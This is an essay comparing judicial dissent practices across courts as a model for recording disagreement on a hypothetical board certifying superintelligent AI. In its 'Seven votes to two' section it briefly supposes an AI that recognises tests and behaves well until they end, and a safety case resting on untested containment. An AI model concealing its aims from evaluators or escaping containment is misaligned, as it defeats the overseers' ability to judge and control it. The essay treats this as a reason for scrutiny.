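# Judicial dissenting opinions as a model for recording expert disagreement in AI safety rulings

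## What a dissenting opinion is, and what a superintelligence safety ruling would decide

A dissenting opinion, or dissent, is a written statement by one or more judges who reject the result their court has reached. The court publishes it with the judgment. It is not binding, but lawyers and later judges may cite it. Dissents arise where several judges decide a case together, mostly in courts of appeal and constitutional courts. Some of these courts publish signed dissents, while others do not allow them, keep the judges' discussion and votes secret, and issue one judgment in the name of the whole bench. Several international courts have their own rules for separate opinions, a wider category that includes both dissents and opinions that accept the result for other reasons.

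Panels of experts outside the law face the same choice. One such panel would have to rule on whether a superintelligent AI system, meaning one that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks, is safe to build. No such panel exists yet, so any view of how it should record disagreement has to rely on analogies with courts, with the agencies that license medicines, reactors and spaceflight, and with the new bodies that oversee AI.

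### From vote to judgment

The Supreme Court of the United States has nine Justices. According to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, they hear the lawyers in public and then meet in a conference that nobody else may attend, not even their clerks. Each Justice speaks without interruption, starting with the Chief Justice and continuing in order of seniority, and they then vote in the same order. The Chief Justice assigns the opinion of the Court to a member of the majority. If the Chief Justice is in the minority, the most senior Justice in the majority assigns it. The most senior dissenter can assign the dissent in the same way, and any Justice may write a separate opinion.

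A majority opinion decides the case and gives the reasons of more than half of the judges. On a full bench, five Justices must accept all of its contents, so an author who ignores colleagues' comments can lose the majority while drafting. U.S. Courts notes that in a close case, a draft dissent sometimes becomes the majority opinion because one or more Justices change their votes after reading both drafts.

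A judge who agrees with the result of a case but not the reasoning may write a concurring opinion. Suppose six of nine judges reject an appeal, four because the claim came too late and two because the statute never covered it. The appeal fails, but neither set of reasons has the five votes needed for a majority. Lawyers call the opinion of the four a plurality opinion, and lower courts may struggle to work out what rule the case laid down. A common-law judge who has doubts but does not dissent can put *dubitante* ("doubting") after his or her name. The American appeals judge Henry Friendly once recorded "the gravest doubts" but went along with the majority because he could not prove his intuition that the result was wrong.

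The reasons matter because of precedent, an earlier decision that bears on later ones. A precedent is binding if the later court must follow it, and persuasive if the court may give it weight but need not follow it. In common-law systems, the majority opinion of the highest court binds the courts below, while concurring and dissenting opinions are at most persuasive. The highest court can also overrule its own earlier decision, declaring that it is no longer law. Justia's *Reading a Supreme Court Decision* gives the standard American example of a dissent that anticipated a later ruling, Justice John Marshall Harlan's in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which denounced the "separate but equal" principle behind racial segregation. In 1954 the Court rejected that principle for public schools. This one case does not show how often dissents anticipate later rulings.

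Germany's constitutional court, which sits in two Senates of eight, does not always decide by simple majority. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Reaching a decision*, one member, the reporting Justice, prepares a written analysis with a draft decision, and the Senate deliberates on it in private. If the vote is tied four to four, the court cannot declare a violation of the constitution. Under the Federal Constitutional Court Act (1951), the court needs two-thirds of the Senate's members to rule against the respondent in a few grave matters, including banning a political party and impeaching the Federal President. Most cases go instead to Chambers of three, which must be unanimous. If the three Justices cannot agree, the Senate takes the case over. A court must therefore settle separately how much disagreement a valid decision allows and how much of it the public sees.

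### How much a court discloses

A court can publish dissents and still deliberate in private, as American and German courts do. What courts release afterwards varies from almost nothing to everything each judge thinks about the case.

| What the court publishes | Size of the split | The losing argument | Names of dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsigned judgment | No | No | No |
| Judgment with a vote count | Yes | No | No |
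| Anonymous separate opinion | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Signed dissent | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Opinions seriatim (each judge in turn) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with each majority judge's own reasons |

Continental European courts traditionally issued a single unsigned judgment. Mavčič, in *Importance of Dissenting and Concurring Opinions (Separate Opinions)*, describes European constitutional courts as issuing decisions "impersonally", so readers cannot tell from the text whether the judges were unanimous. The Court of Justice of the European Union still works this way. Among EU member states, I-CONnect's *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions* lists only Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Malta as still prohibiting separate opinions.

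However, a court can issue an unsigned opinion without keeping the vote secret. The US Supreme Court decides some cases *per curiam* ("by the court"), in opinions that do not identify their author, according to the Appalachian State University Library. Individual Justices sometimes attach signed dissents to these opinions.

Courts more rarely release only the vote count. Kelemen (2013), in *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts*, describes how the German court did so in the early 1950s, in a dispute over whether the treaties for a European Defence Community were compatible with the constitution. In response to rumours of a close vote, the court disclosed that twenty judges had voted in favour and two against, without revealing how any individual judge had voted.

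Anonymous opinions have a longer record. The constitutional court of Bavaria has allowed dissents since 1948 but publishes them without the dissenter's name. Kelemen reports that the main legal database in the Czech Republic carried separate opinions with only the judges' initials, though anyone who knew the court could probably tell who they were. Other courts have limited the publication of dissents in different ways. Bremen's state court published a dissent only if its author asked, and stopped using the procedure in 1968. Latvia's constitutional court kept dissents in the case file for three months before publishing them, so that the judgment appeared alone at first.

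US Supreme Court Justices normally sign their dissents, and the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Educational Resources* describes their disagreements as "fully exposed to the public". The German court adds dissents to the decision and names the dissenters. The European Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice also allow signed opinions. The table has "usually" in this row because writing a dissent may be optional. A German Justice who loses the vote *may* write one, and a Justice who doesn't is not counted among the dissenters unless the court also gives the tally.

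Under the seriatim practice, traditional in English appeal courts, each judge delivers a full opinion, and there need not be an opinion of the court. Readers compare the opinions to find the ground that most of the judges share. This practice discloses the most, but it also takes the most work to read. The US Supreme Court often followed it in its first years, before Chief Justice John Marshall steered the court towards issuing a single opinion.

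Some courts have changed their rules on dissent. Germany's constitutional court permitted signed dissents in 1970, nineteen years after its creation, and Lithuania's followed in 2008, after fifteen years without them. By 2013, on Kelemen's count, most European constitutional courts allowed separate opinions. Supporters of the trend mainly cite accountability and the growth of the law, while opponents mainly cite judges' independence and the authority of the judgment.

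### A ruling without a tribunal

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They did so in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

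A short preface describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated some months after the launch, uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. Anyone who had to decide which systems needed permission would have to resolve this seemingly small difference.

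The statement names no body to find the consensus. It does not say what share of scientists would make a consensus broad, which scientists count, or how anyone should ask them. No existing body has the job either. Signatures are no substitute, since they measure support for the prohibition and come from actors and clergy as well as researchers. (Even the count is unsettled: the statement's own page gives 71,390, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015.)

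Supporters of a prohibition also differ on what they are asking for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compares it to an ordinary demand for adequate safety measures. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a later declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the two conditions. It also demands review, before development, of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable, but does not name a reviewer.

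There is currently no expert consensus on the dangers of superintelligence for a ruling to certify. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, cites the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the dangers, and Yann LeCun dismisses them. The site, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would be fatal to humanity, presents the split as a sign of an immature field. Whether or not that explanation is right, a body asked to rule today would face the same disagreement.

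Max Tegmark, the institute's president, sketched such a body, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball. The developer of a powerful system would have to show that its harms are acceptably small and, for the most powerful systems, that people can keep them under control. Experts with no financial stake would judge the evidence. Under his plan, the law would not need to define superintelligence, because it would list the harms that society refuses to accept.

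Ball doubts that the analogy holds. He says aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about an aircraft's many parts, such as whether a turbine meets a given technical standard, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. He finds it hard to say what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. He expects a general AI regulator to drift from catastrophe into matters such as job losses, where established industries could use it to block change. He also argues that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system to learn whether it is safe, and that under a prohibition only a specially approved group could do so. A panel ruling that a system is safe *to build* would face this problem, because it would be judging something that did not yet fully exist.

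Certification here means a formal ruling by an authorised body that a specified system may be built or used because it meets a stated safety standard. This section calls the hypothetical body that would certify superintelligence the certifying board. Its ruling would concern the statement's first condition and leave the second, public support, to politics. Unlike a supreme court's decision on what a statute means, which is the law until someone changes it, the board's finding that a machine is safe would be a prediction and could turn out to be wrong.

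### Seven votes to two

Suppose the certifying board has nine members, and a developer asks it for permission to build a superintelligent system. The developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system meets the standard. The board votes 7 to 2 that the system is safe to build.

One dissenter says the tests cannot reveal concealed aims. A system with goals its developers never intended might recognise a test and behave well until the test was over. The other dissenter says the safety case rests on an untested assumption that containment would work, meaning that the barriers would stop the system from acting on the outside world.

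A majority of seven out of nine would satisfy a two-thirds rule, like the one for banning a German political party, but not a unanimity rule, like the one for a German Chamber. Whether it would amount to "broad scientific consensus" is unclear, because the statement includes no numerical threshold.

A single unsigned ruling would tell the public that the board considers the system safe to build, and why. A vote tally would also show that two experts disagreed, but not whether they disagreed for the same reason. Anonymous opinions would explain their worries, and signed opinions would also show who held them and what expertise they had. If all nine members wrote full opinions, readers might find that four members of the majority relied on the tests and three on the containment, so the board would have seven votes for safety but no agreed reason for it.

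Under a simple majority rule the developer may now start building. What should the public receive from the board besides the result?

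## The case for signed, published dissents

Judges in common-law systems, which descend from England's, generally want the losing argument published in full under its author's name. The case for this practice comes mostly from lectures by judges who wrote dissents themselves and sometimes enjoyed it. Justice Antonin Scalia, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1986 to 2016, said in a 1994 lecture that writing an opinion without having to accommodate colleagues was "an unparalleled pleasure".

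### From speaking in turn to signed dissents

Bumatay (2024) notes that under the old seriatim practice, lawyers had to count the votes for and against to work out the result. In the early US Supreme Court, the most junior Justice gave his opinion first. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *SCHS Quarterly* (1984), the first opinion in the Court's first reported case, *Georgia v. Brailsford* (1792), was a dissent, which caused considerable confusion about where the majority stood.

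John Marshall, Chief Justice from 1801 to 1835, moved the Supreme Court to a single opinion in each case, which he usually wrote himself. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2024) writes in *William Howard Taft and the Importance of Unanimity*, the text of a 2002 lecture, that there were no dissents and one separate concurrence in his first four years. Marshall said that the author revised each opinion until every judge approved of it, but he also admitted that when he disagreed with the Court, his custom was to "acquiesce silently".

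William Johnson, whom President Thomas Jefferson appointed in 1804, was less willing to go along. He came from a South Carolina court where each judge gave his own opinion in nearly half of the reported decisions. In 1805 he wrote what scholars call the Supreme Court's first real dissent, and over his thirty years on the Court he wrote nearly half of its 70 recorded dissents. His colleagues disliked this. He told Jefferson in 1822 that after one early disagreement he heard nothing for the rest of the session but "lectures on the Indecency of Judges cutting at each other". Separate opinions became more common anyway. According to figures that Scalia cited, about 15 per cent of the Court's cases up to 1928 had a dissent or a concurrence. In a term shortly before his lecture, 71 per cent did.

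In London, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council did not publish dissents until 1966. The Committee was the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire and still serves 29 jurisdictions. Lady Rose (2026), in *Same Law*, traces its secrecy to a royal order of 1627, which formalised the convention of a single opinion and confidential deliberations. In 1878 one member, Sir Fitzroy Kelly, told the press that he had dissented in a church case, and the *Church Times* quoted him calling the judgment "iniquitous". A second order promptly prohibited both dissenting and concurring judgments. It lasted until the Judicial Committee (Dissenting Opinions) Order 1966, which was largely the work of Australia's Chief Justice, Sir Garfield Barwick. (A ministerial answer in Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, confirms that the 1966 order governs the right to publish a dissent.)

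Despite the secrecy, the public learned of Kelly's disagreement, but as an insult in a newspaper instead of a reasoned opinion. Allowing dissents has not made them common. Rose counts 3 dissenting judgments among the 49 that the Committee handed down in 2024–25.

The best-known defence of the practice comes from Charles Evans Hughes, a former Associate Justice who later became Chief Justice. In 1928 he wrote that a dissent in a court of last resort appeals to "the brooding spirit of the law" and to "the intelligence of a future day". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2007) calls the line famous in *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*. It covers only a dissent's effect on later courts, but she and other defenders also claim more immediate effects on the majority's reasoning, the reach of the ruling, the judges themselves and other institutions.

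### Making the majority answer

Because judges circulate their drafts, a dissent can change the majority opinion before either is published. In Ginsburg's experience, there is "nothing better than an impressive dissent" for improving an opinion of the Court. Her example is her majority opinion that the Virginia Military Institute could not refuse to admit women. She thought the published version was far better than her first draft, and credited Scalia's dissent.

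Scalia said that a draft dissent often led the majority to cut its weaker assertions and narrow its rule, and he called the need to respond "a sure cure for laziness". Ginsburg once wrote a dissent for herself and one colleague that became the opinion of the Court, with only two Justices against it.

In *Dissenting judgments* (2012), Lord Kerr, then a member of the UK Supreme Court, argues that an objection does not go away because the court does not publish it. He would rather see it "plainly put and forthrightly countered" than left to surface on the next occasion, and he thinks a majority that answers it convincingly will carry more authority. Lord Neuberger, then the same court's President, blamed "compulsory unanimity" for incomprehensible or inconsistent decisions by the European Union's Court of Justice, according to New Law Journal.

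A dissent can improve the majority opinion even if it is never published. Justice Louis Brandeis, who served from 1916 to 1939, would withdraw a dissent if the majority improved its opinion enough, and his unpublished opinions fill a book. His colleagues knew, however, that he could have published them. On a court that bans dissents, members can still object in private. Scalia accepted that such objections often lead to changes, but argued that they are never as thoroughly researched or as forceful as an opinion prepared for publication.

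The claim therefore depends on judges working harder on a public dissent than on a private memorandum. It also depends on timing, since a dissent is less likely to change anything once the other judges have committed themselves. Even the US Supreme Court does not fully meet this second condition. Scalia wished his colleagues would wait for the dissent before joining the majority's draft, but said this was not their practice.

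### Limiting the ruling

Justice William Brennan's *In Defense of Dissents* (1986) argues that a dissent can do "damage control" by drawing attention to the limits of a ruling that the dissenters think is too broad. O'Connor explains that the dissent alerts future litigants, and everyone else who has to live under the ruling, to its precise scope.

The size of the vote also indicates how far the Court is likely to extend a ruling. Scalia imagined a law that adds five years to the sentence for a second "crime of violence". Suppose the Court holds by 5 to 4 that a robber who brandishes a gun without firing it has committed one. Prosecutors can infer that the Court is unlikely to extend the phrase to someone who kidnaps by trickery. If the Court had issued the same ruling as a single institutional judgment, prosecutors would not know that the robber's case was close to the limit.

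A dissent can limit a ruling only if it describes the ruling fairly, and dissenters have an incentive not to. Justice Robert Jackson complained that they often exaggerate what the majority has held and then "blast away at the excess". A lawyer with a similar case is left wondering whether the majority meant what it seemed to say or what the minority accused it of. A dissent meant to limit a ruling could therefore spread a broader reading of it. Scalia answered that the majority can always disavow the exaggeration, and he made a point of replying to dissents when he wrote for the Court. This function of dissents therefore depends on the first one, which is making the majority answer.

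A 5–4 vote gives some indication of how those nine justices will decide the next case, but Scalia acknowledged that this information goes out of date as they leave the bench.

More opinions can also make a ruling harder to read. In *Judgment writing in the Supreme Court*, Lady Hale wants each British Justice to be free to write, provided there is never any doubt about what the court decided and why. She admits that her own court had not always managed this. In one recent case, she says, only an astute reader would have noticed what a majority, including her, had thought.

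### Making each judge answerable

Jefferson made the argument from accountability in an 1822 letter to Johnson, in which he called unanimous opinions convenient for "the lazy, the modest and the incompetent". He wrote that judges who hold office for life answer for their conduct only through impeachment and their individual reputations. He argued that a unanimous opinion shields them from both, because nobody can tell what any one judge thought, or even whether the judge who delivered the opinion agreed with it.

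Scalia thought that signing opinions also forces judges to be consistent. A judge who casts the fifth vote for a legal theory in one case and for its opposite in a later one risks public embarrassment, but would avoid it if the court published only unsigned judgments.

The Court under William Howard Taft, Chief Justice from 1921 to 1930, shows how much disagreement a joint opinion can conceal. O'Connor reports that 84 per cent of its opinions were unanimous. The legal scholar Robert Post later went through the Justices' conference books and found that in 30 per cent of the unanimous cases a Justice had changed his vote to make the decision unanimous, and in another 12 per cent a Justice had first passed or voted only tentatively. Some had presumably been persuaded, but others had not. Brandeis joined one colleague's opinion after telling him it was "woefully wrong", and anyone reading the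 published opinion would have thought he agreed.

Hughes objected to this kind of unanimity. He wanted judges to agree when they could do so without giving up their convictions, but he thought "merely formal" unanimity was undesirable in a final court, whatever its effect on public opinion at the time. He believed that public confidence ultimately rests on the judges' character and independence.

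This kind of accountability is healthy only if readers can embarrass a judge but cannot end the judge's career. American federal judges have life tenure, so they can usually be unpopular without losing their jobs. Ginsburg does not recommend the practice for every legal system. She points out that common-law judges typically join the bench in middle age, after a successful career in practice or teaching. In many European systems, judges start soon after university and generally depend on more senior judges for promotion, and she thinks unsigned judgments suit that arrangement.

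Scalia conceded that signed dissents have a political drawback even when judges have life tenure. Once everyone knows how each Justice voted in a controversial 5–4 case, presidents, senators and lobby groups can treat the next vacancy as a chance to reverse the decision, and the appointment becomes something like a referendum on the constitution. He considered this tolerable because the US constitution is so hard to amend that the public needs some other way to correct the Court. That defence would be much weaker in a country where amendment is easy.

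### Alerting legislators and higher courts

In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at a Goodyear tyre plant whose pay had fallen 15 to 40 per cent behind that of men doing the same job. The majority held that she should have challenged each discriminatory pay decision within 180 days. Ginsburg's dissent argued that this ignored how workplaces operate, because an employee often does not know what her colleagues earn. It ended by appealing to legislators: "The ball is in Congress' court." The House of Representatives passed a corrective bill that July, and a later version became law in 2009.

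Ginsburg also read a summary of this dissent aloud in the courtroom. Justices normally summarise only the majority opinion there, so a justice who dissents aloud is telling the press and public that the dissenters consider the ruling not just wrong but "importantly and grievously misguided". Ginsburg had dissented aloud only six times in her previous thirteen terms.

Lower-court judges write dissents for other judges. US federal appeals courts cover separate regions, and one court's decision does not bind the others. A dissenting judge warns courts in other regions not to adopt the majority's rule too readily. If another court sides with the dissenter, the two regions have conflicting law, and the Supreme Court may take a case to settle it. The losing party can also cite the dissent as evidence that the question is difficult enough to deserve review.

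Kerr describes an unusual British case in which a lone dissent had this effect directly. A child, Declan O'Byrne, alleged that a defective vaccine had damaged his brain, and the case depended on the meaning of a European directive. A national court had to refer such a question to the EU's Court of Justice unless the answer was too clear to allow any other reading. Four of the five judges in the House of Lords found it clear. Lord Rodger did not, and the disagreement was itself evidence that the answer was not obvious. His dissent led to a reference, which bore out his doubts.

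A dissent works as a warning only if someone with the power to act is paying attention. Congress can rewrite an employment statute, but it cannot overturn a constitutional ruling with an ordinary law, and no court sits above the Supreme Court. Dissents also lose value as warnings if judges attach them to most rulings, because legislators then learn little from each new one. This is a practical reason for the restraint that Ginsburg recommends.

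### Keeping the alternative available

Hughes's appeal to a future day treats a dissent as a record that later courts can use. If a court comes to regret a decision, it already has a different answer from a judge who heard the original arguments. Ginsburg cites Justice Benjamin Curtis's dissent in *Dred Scott*, the case in which the Court held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens, and O'Connor cites Harlan's in *Plessy*.

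An argument recorded in a dissent can be useful even if nobody ever adopts it. Scalia gave the example of *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the Court relied on a constitutional right of privacy. Students who want the case against such a right can find it in the same decision, in the dissents of Justices Hugo Black and Potter Stewart. Scalia also thought that dissents protect a court's reputation in the long run, because when a ruling turns out to have been a terrible mistake, people can see that some of the judges recognised the danger.

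The alternative proposed in a dissent is useful in practice only if the question comes up again, the later court is free to overrule the earlier one, and the dissent offers a rule that judges could apply. Even then, the correction mostly benefits future litigants and may come too late for the people who lost the first case.

Kerr doubts that any of this explains why judges dissent or justifies their doing so. He argues that no judge can predict whether a dissent will ever have an effect, and that the celebrated ones are famous partly because they are so rare. He agrees with his colleague Lord Brown that most dissents in final appeals will never influence anything, and that a judge who is clear that the majority is wrong should write one anyway. Brennan likewise held that judges have a responsibility to articulate significant and deeply held disagreement.

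The argument that judges owe the public an honest account of what they think differs in kind from the other five, which justify dissents by their effects. Evidence that dissents rarely have any effect should count heavily against those five arguments, but not against this one. Defenders often use both kinds of argument together, which makes their position harder to refute.

### When to hold back

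None of these judges wants a published opinion for every disagreement. Brennan granted that dissent for its own sake has no value. Scalia disapproved of concurrences that only restate the majority's point better. Ginsburg, who had lectured on the subject as early as 1989 in *Remarks on Writing Separately* (Gallagher Law Library, 2011), told judges to ask themselves whether a dissent is really necessary. She pointed to the extra weight of the unanimous opinion in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which rejected school segregation. When officials in Little Rock, Arkansas, resisted that ruling, all nine Justices signed the Court's reply as joint authors.

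Ginsburg's model was Brandeis, who thought that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly. She applied this to cases such as an ambiguous provision of the tax code, where Congress can step in if the Court gets it wrong. Kerr disagreed with Brandeis and would prefer that a court not settle the law at all if it cannot settle it correctly. Law & Liberty's *The Indispensability of Judicial Dissent* raises the more practical difficulty that judges often cannot tell which cases will turn out to matter, because a series of minor exceptions can eventually undo a whole doctrine.

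O'Connor went further than Ginsburg in praising unanimity. Her lecture was a tribute to Taft, who wrote only about 20 dissents in nearly ten years and, on one estimate, suppressed at least 200 dissenting votes by his colleagues. But she did not want to return to his methods. She believed dissents show the losing side that the Court took its views seriously, and can sometimes strengthen the Court's legitimacy. She also thought Taft and Marshall had built up a "nest egg" of public respect, which later Justices could draw on when they disagreed in public but should not squander.

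Scalia made a similar concession. He was sure that dissents improved the Supreme Court's prestige in his own day, but allowed that the effect might be different for a newly established court. A certifying board for superintelligence would be new, so on this point two of the strongest advocates of published dissent support it only with reservations.

Restraint also applies to tone. In 1941 Lord Atkin dissented alone in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a case about a wartime power to detain anyone the Home Secretary had "reasonable cause to believe" was hostile. The majority held that the minister needed only a good-faith belief that he had such cause. Atkin compared this reading to Humpty Dumpty's claim that words mean whatever he chooses. In *Judicial Courage and the Decorum of Dissent* (2017), Susan Kiefel, then Chief Justice of Australia, recounts that the Lord Chancellor asked Atkin to remove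 the joke. He refused, and for a considerable time his colleagues would not speak to him or have lunch with him. Kiefel thought the request perfectly proper. Lawyers now celebrate the dissent, but its argument did not depend on the joke.

### Doubt without dissent

A *dubitante* opinion, the form that Friendly's "gravest doubts" took, can be specific. In a 2004 case, the American appeals judge Frank Easterbrook argued that his colleagues had ignored four Supreme Court decisions protecting anonymous speech. But a more recent ruling kept him from being confident that they were wrong about how the Supreme Court would now vote. He therefore went along with them, but explained his objection and why he had not acted on it.

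*Dubitante* opinions are rare. A 2005 search of Westlaw, a legal database, found the term in 626 American opinions, only twelve of them from the Supreme Court. Four federal appeals judges accounted for nearly half of the uses. In principle, these opinions distinguish a judge who is convinced from one who is barely persuaded, which a vote count cannot do. But judges can also use them to avoid the unpleasantness of dissenting. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller described the *dubitante* judge as one who "cannot quite bring himself to record an open dissent". Unless the judge explains the doubt as carefully as Easterbrook did, readers may be unable to tell whether the judge was uncertain or just reluctant to dissent.

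## The case for secret deliberation and a single judgment

In much of continental Europe, a judge who loses the vote traditionally says nothing about it in public. These countries belong to the civil-law tradition, which descends from Roman law and relies on comprehensive written codes. Grimm, who sat on Germany's constitutional court for twelve years, sums up the attitude as "The court adjudicates, not the judge" in *Some Remarks on the Use of Dissenting Opinions in Continental Europe*.

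Several judges who had to keep this silence have defended it. Some of their reasons would also apply to a certifying board, particularly if governments appointed its members for short terms.

### What the rules forbid

In France, both the discussion and the vote are secret. Members of the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, swear to preserve this secrecy. According to *The Separate Opinions of a Justice of a Constitutional Court* (Pūraitė-Andrikienė, 2023), the council may not even describe a decision as unanimous, because this could help outsiders discover how its members voted. (If it announced every unanimous vote, outsiders could infer a split whenever it didn't.) However, Pasquino (2010), a political theorist, notes that the council opens its debates and votes to researchers after 25 years.

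The fifteen judges of Italy's Constitutional Court vote in front of each other but keep no record of the votes, and disclosing them is a crime. Belgium also punishes disclosure under its criminal code. Article 30 of Austria's Constitutional Court Act keeps voting results from the public, and the courts of Luxembourg and Malta follow a similar practice.

The Italian rule can conceal very narrow decisions. In *Presentazione del libro di Nicolò Zanon, "Le opinioni dissenzienti in Corte costituzionale"*, a talk from October 2025, the constitutional lawyer Mazzarolli points out that the court can sit with only eleven judges, so six can strike down a statute. If twelve sit and divide equally, the president's vote decides. The only outward clue to disagreement is a change of author. The judge who reports on a case normally writes the judgment too, so if a colleague writes it, the reporting judge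 probably disagreed, though illness could also explain the change.

Under Article 35 of the Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union, deliberations "shall be and shall remain secret". The rule also binds the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and it conceals even how many judges supported a judgment. Azizi (2011), then a judge of the General Court, gives the fullest defence of the rule in *Unveiling the EU Courts' Internal Decision-Making Process*.

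### The court speaks for the law

Pasquino traces the French practice to royal ordinances of the early sixteenth century. Judges decided cases in place of the king, who could have only one will. The Revolution replaced the king with the people but kept the practice.

Legal theory later supplied another reason not to publish dissents. Grimm explains that under the great codes of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, lawyers believed that every legal question had one correct answer. Any other answer was an error, and a court had no reason to publish errors in an official document. In *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts*, Kelemen cites a nineteenth-century German commission that thought the law would develop through "careful reflection in libraries", not through polemical dissents.

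Grimm says that much of this theory has lost its following. The idea of a single correct answer suits engineering better than law, since containment either will or won't hold a superintelligent system. But a certifying board could not know when it ruled which members were mistaken, so if it left out the minority view, it might be omitting the correct one.

Modern defenders put more weight on the losing side's willingness to accept the result. The American political scientist Martin Shapiro, in *Courts* (1981), starts with two people who ask a third to settle their quarrel. Once the third picks a winner, the loser sees two against one. Courts soften this by presenting the outcome as what the law requires rather than what the judge prefers. A published dissent weakens that claim because it shows a qualified judge reading the same law in the loser's favour.

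Roellecke (2001), in *Sondervotum*, borrows a related idea from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, that "procedures absorb protests". By taking part in a trial, the parties commit themselves step by step to its outcome, and the loser ends up isolated, with no public support for a protest. Mels (2003), in *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Conseil constitutionnel*, argues that a court owes the loser a persuasive ruling, not affirmation, and that separate opinions make rulings less persuasive.

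Dissents may also encourage people to wait for a different bench. The Conseil constitutionnel replaces a third of its members every three years. In *La transposition des opinions dissidentes en France est-elle souhaitable?* (2000), Luchaire, a former member of the council, fears that politicians would expect dissenters to become the majority soon and would take the council's decisions less seriously. Azizi similarly expects that parties who had a minority of the judges on their side would appeal more often, and that lawyers would try to predict rulings from the composition of the panel.

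Roellecke points out, however, that people have known for centuries that judges could have decided differently, and he concludes that nobody needs dissents to learn this. It also follows that a dissent reveals less than defenders of secrecy fear.

### Shielding judges from the people who appoint them

Each EU member state's government proposes its own candidate for the Court of Justice, and the governments appoint judges for six-year terms that can be renewed. If votes were public, a judge who wanted a second term would have a reason to favour their home state. Azizi argues that even the appearance of such an incentive damages a court, and that secrecy removes it, though he does not claim that judges would give in. Some judges face reappointment very soon. After Sweden joined the EU, its first judge on what is now the General Court had a term of only about seven months.

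Schermers and Waelbroeck (2001), in *Judicial Protection in the European Union*, expect judges to face more pressure from voters at home than from governments, because voters may think "their" judge should support the national interest. The judicial trilemma generalizes this problem. It is the claim that a court cannot keep its judges independent, allow them to be reappointed and publish their individual positions all at once.

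Luchaire makes a similar argument about France, where the President of the Republic and the presidents of the two houses of parliament each choose three members of the council. He thinks that if votes were public, observers would attribute each member's vote to the politics of whoever appointed them, and a member who voted against that politician's side would look like a traitor.

Rasmussen and Rasmussen, in *Comment on Katalin Kelemen*, reply that the EU could solve the problem by banning reappointment. This would remove the most obvious source of pressure, but perhaps not all of it. Azizi had already noted that a judge who needs another job after leaving the court has future employers to think about. He suggests that courts that publish dissents should choose judges who are close to retirement or who can return to the ordinary judiciary they came from.

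The argument from independence explains the EU's rule better than Italy's. Italian constitutional judges serve a single nine-year term and cannot be reappointed, yet their deliberations are just as secret. Defenders of Italy's rule must therefore rely mostly on arguments about the authority of the judgment and the quality of the deliberation.

### Compromise without an audience

Pasquino argues that judges whose votes are public have an incentive to maintain a consistent image instead of looking for a compromise. He contrasts the US Supreme Court with Italy's Constitutional Court, whose judges, he says, meet eight hours a day, twelve days a month. In important cases, they discuss a draft by the reporting judge. If a substantial minority has serious objections, the court's president can ask that judge to incorporate them, and the court discusses the draft again until it reaches some form of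 consensus.

The option of dissent could cut this process short. Schermers and Waelbroeck imagine a court president who tells the minority to write up its own view and then adopts the majority's as it stands. When the minority cannot dissent, outvoting it is a more serious step, so the judges keep talking. Schermers and Waelbroeck think this continued discussion is especially valuable in the EU, where a judge may also represent a national legal tradition. Writing while the United Kingdom was still a member, they give the example of the British and Irish judges dissenting together, which would mean that the judgment had taken too little account of the common law.

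Azizi says that outvoted judges in the EU's courts keep helping to improve the judgment, and a reporting judge may have to draft a ruling he or she opposed. He expects that this cooperation would stop if dissents were allowed, because the dissenter would withdraw to write a separate opinion and the other judges would finish the judgment without the dissenter's help.

The Conseil constitutionnel can compromise by issuing an interpretative reservation, which upholds a law on condition that officials read it in a particular way. The law's supporters keep it, and its opponents get a ruling against the use they feared most. Luchaire thinks members would make fewer of these bargains if each could publish a dissent, because everyone would be tempted to stick to their first position.

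Secrecy also makes it easier for judges to change their minds later. Schermers and Waelbroeck argue that a judge who has published a view may feel obliged to stand by it, and Roellecke thinks this has happened in Germany. He argues that a judge who abandons a position from an earlier separate opinion looks fickle, and that colleagues know this and plan for it. Roellecke concludes that separate opinions probably "calcify" constitutional law.

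Scalia considered the same pressure an advantage, because it made judges consistent. So did Paolo Maria Napolitano, then a member of Italy's Constitutional Court, who said that secret voting could become an "alibi" for inconsistency, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Consulta, il giudice Paolo Napolitano chiede di introdurre il diritto di dissentire*. A judge interpreting an unchanged text should usually be able to explain a reversal, but members of a scientific panel ought to change their minds when new results come in, and public commitments could make that harder.

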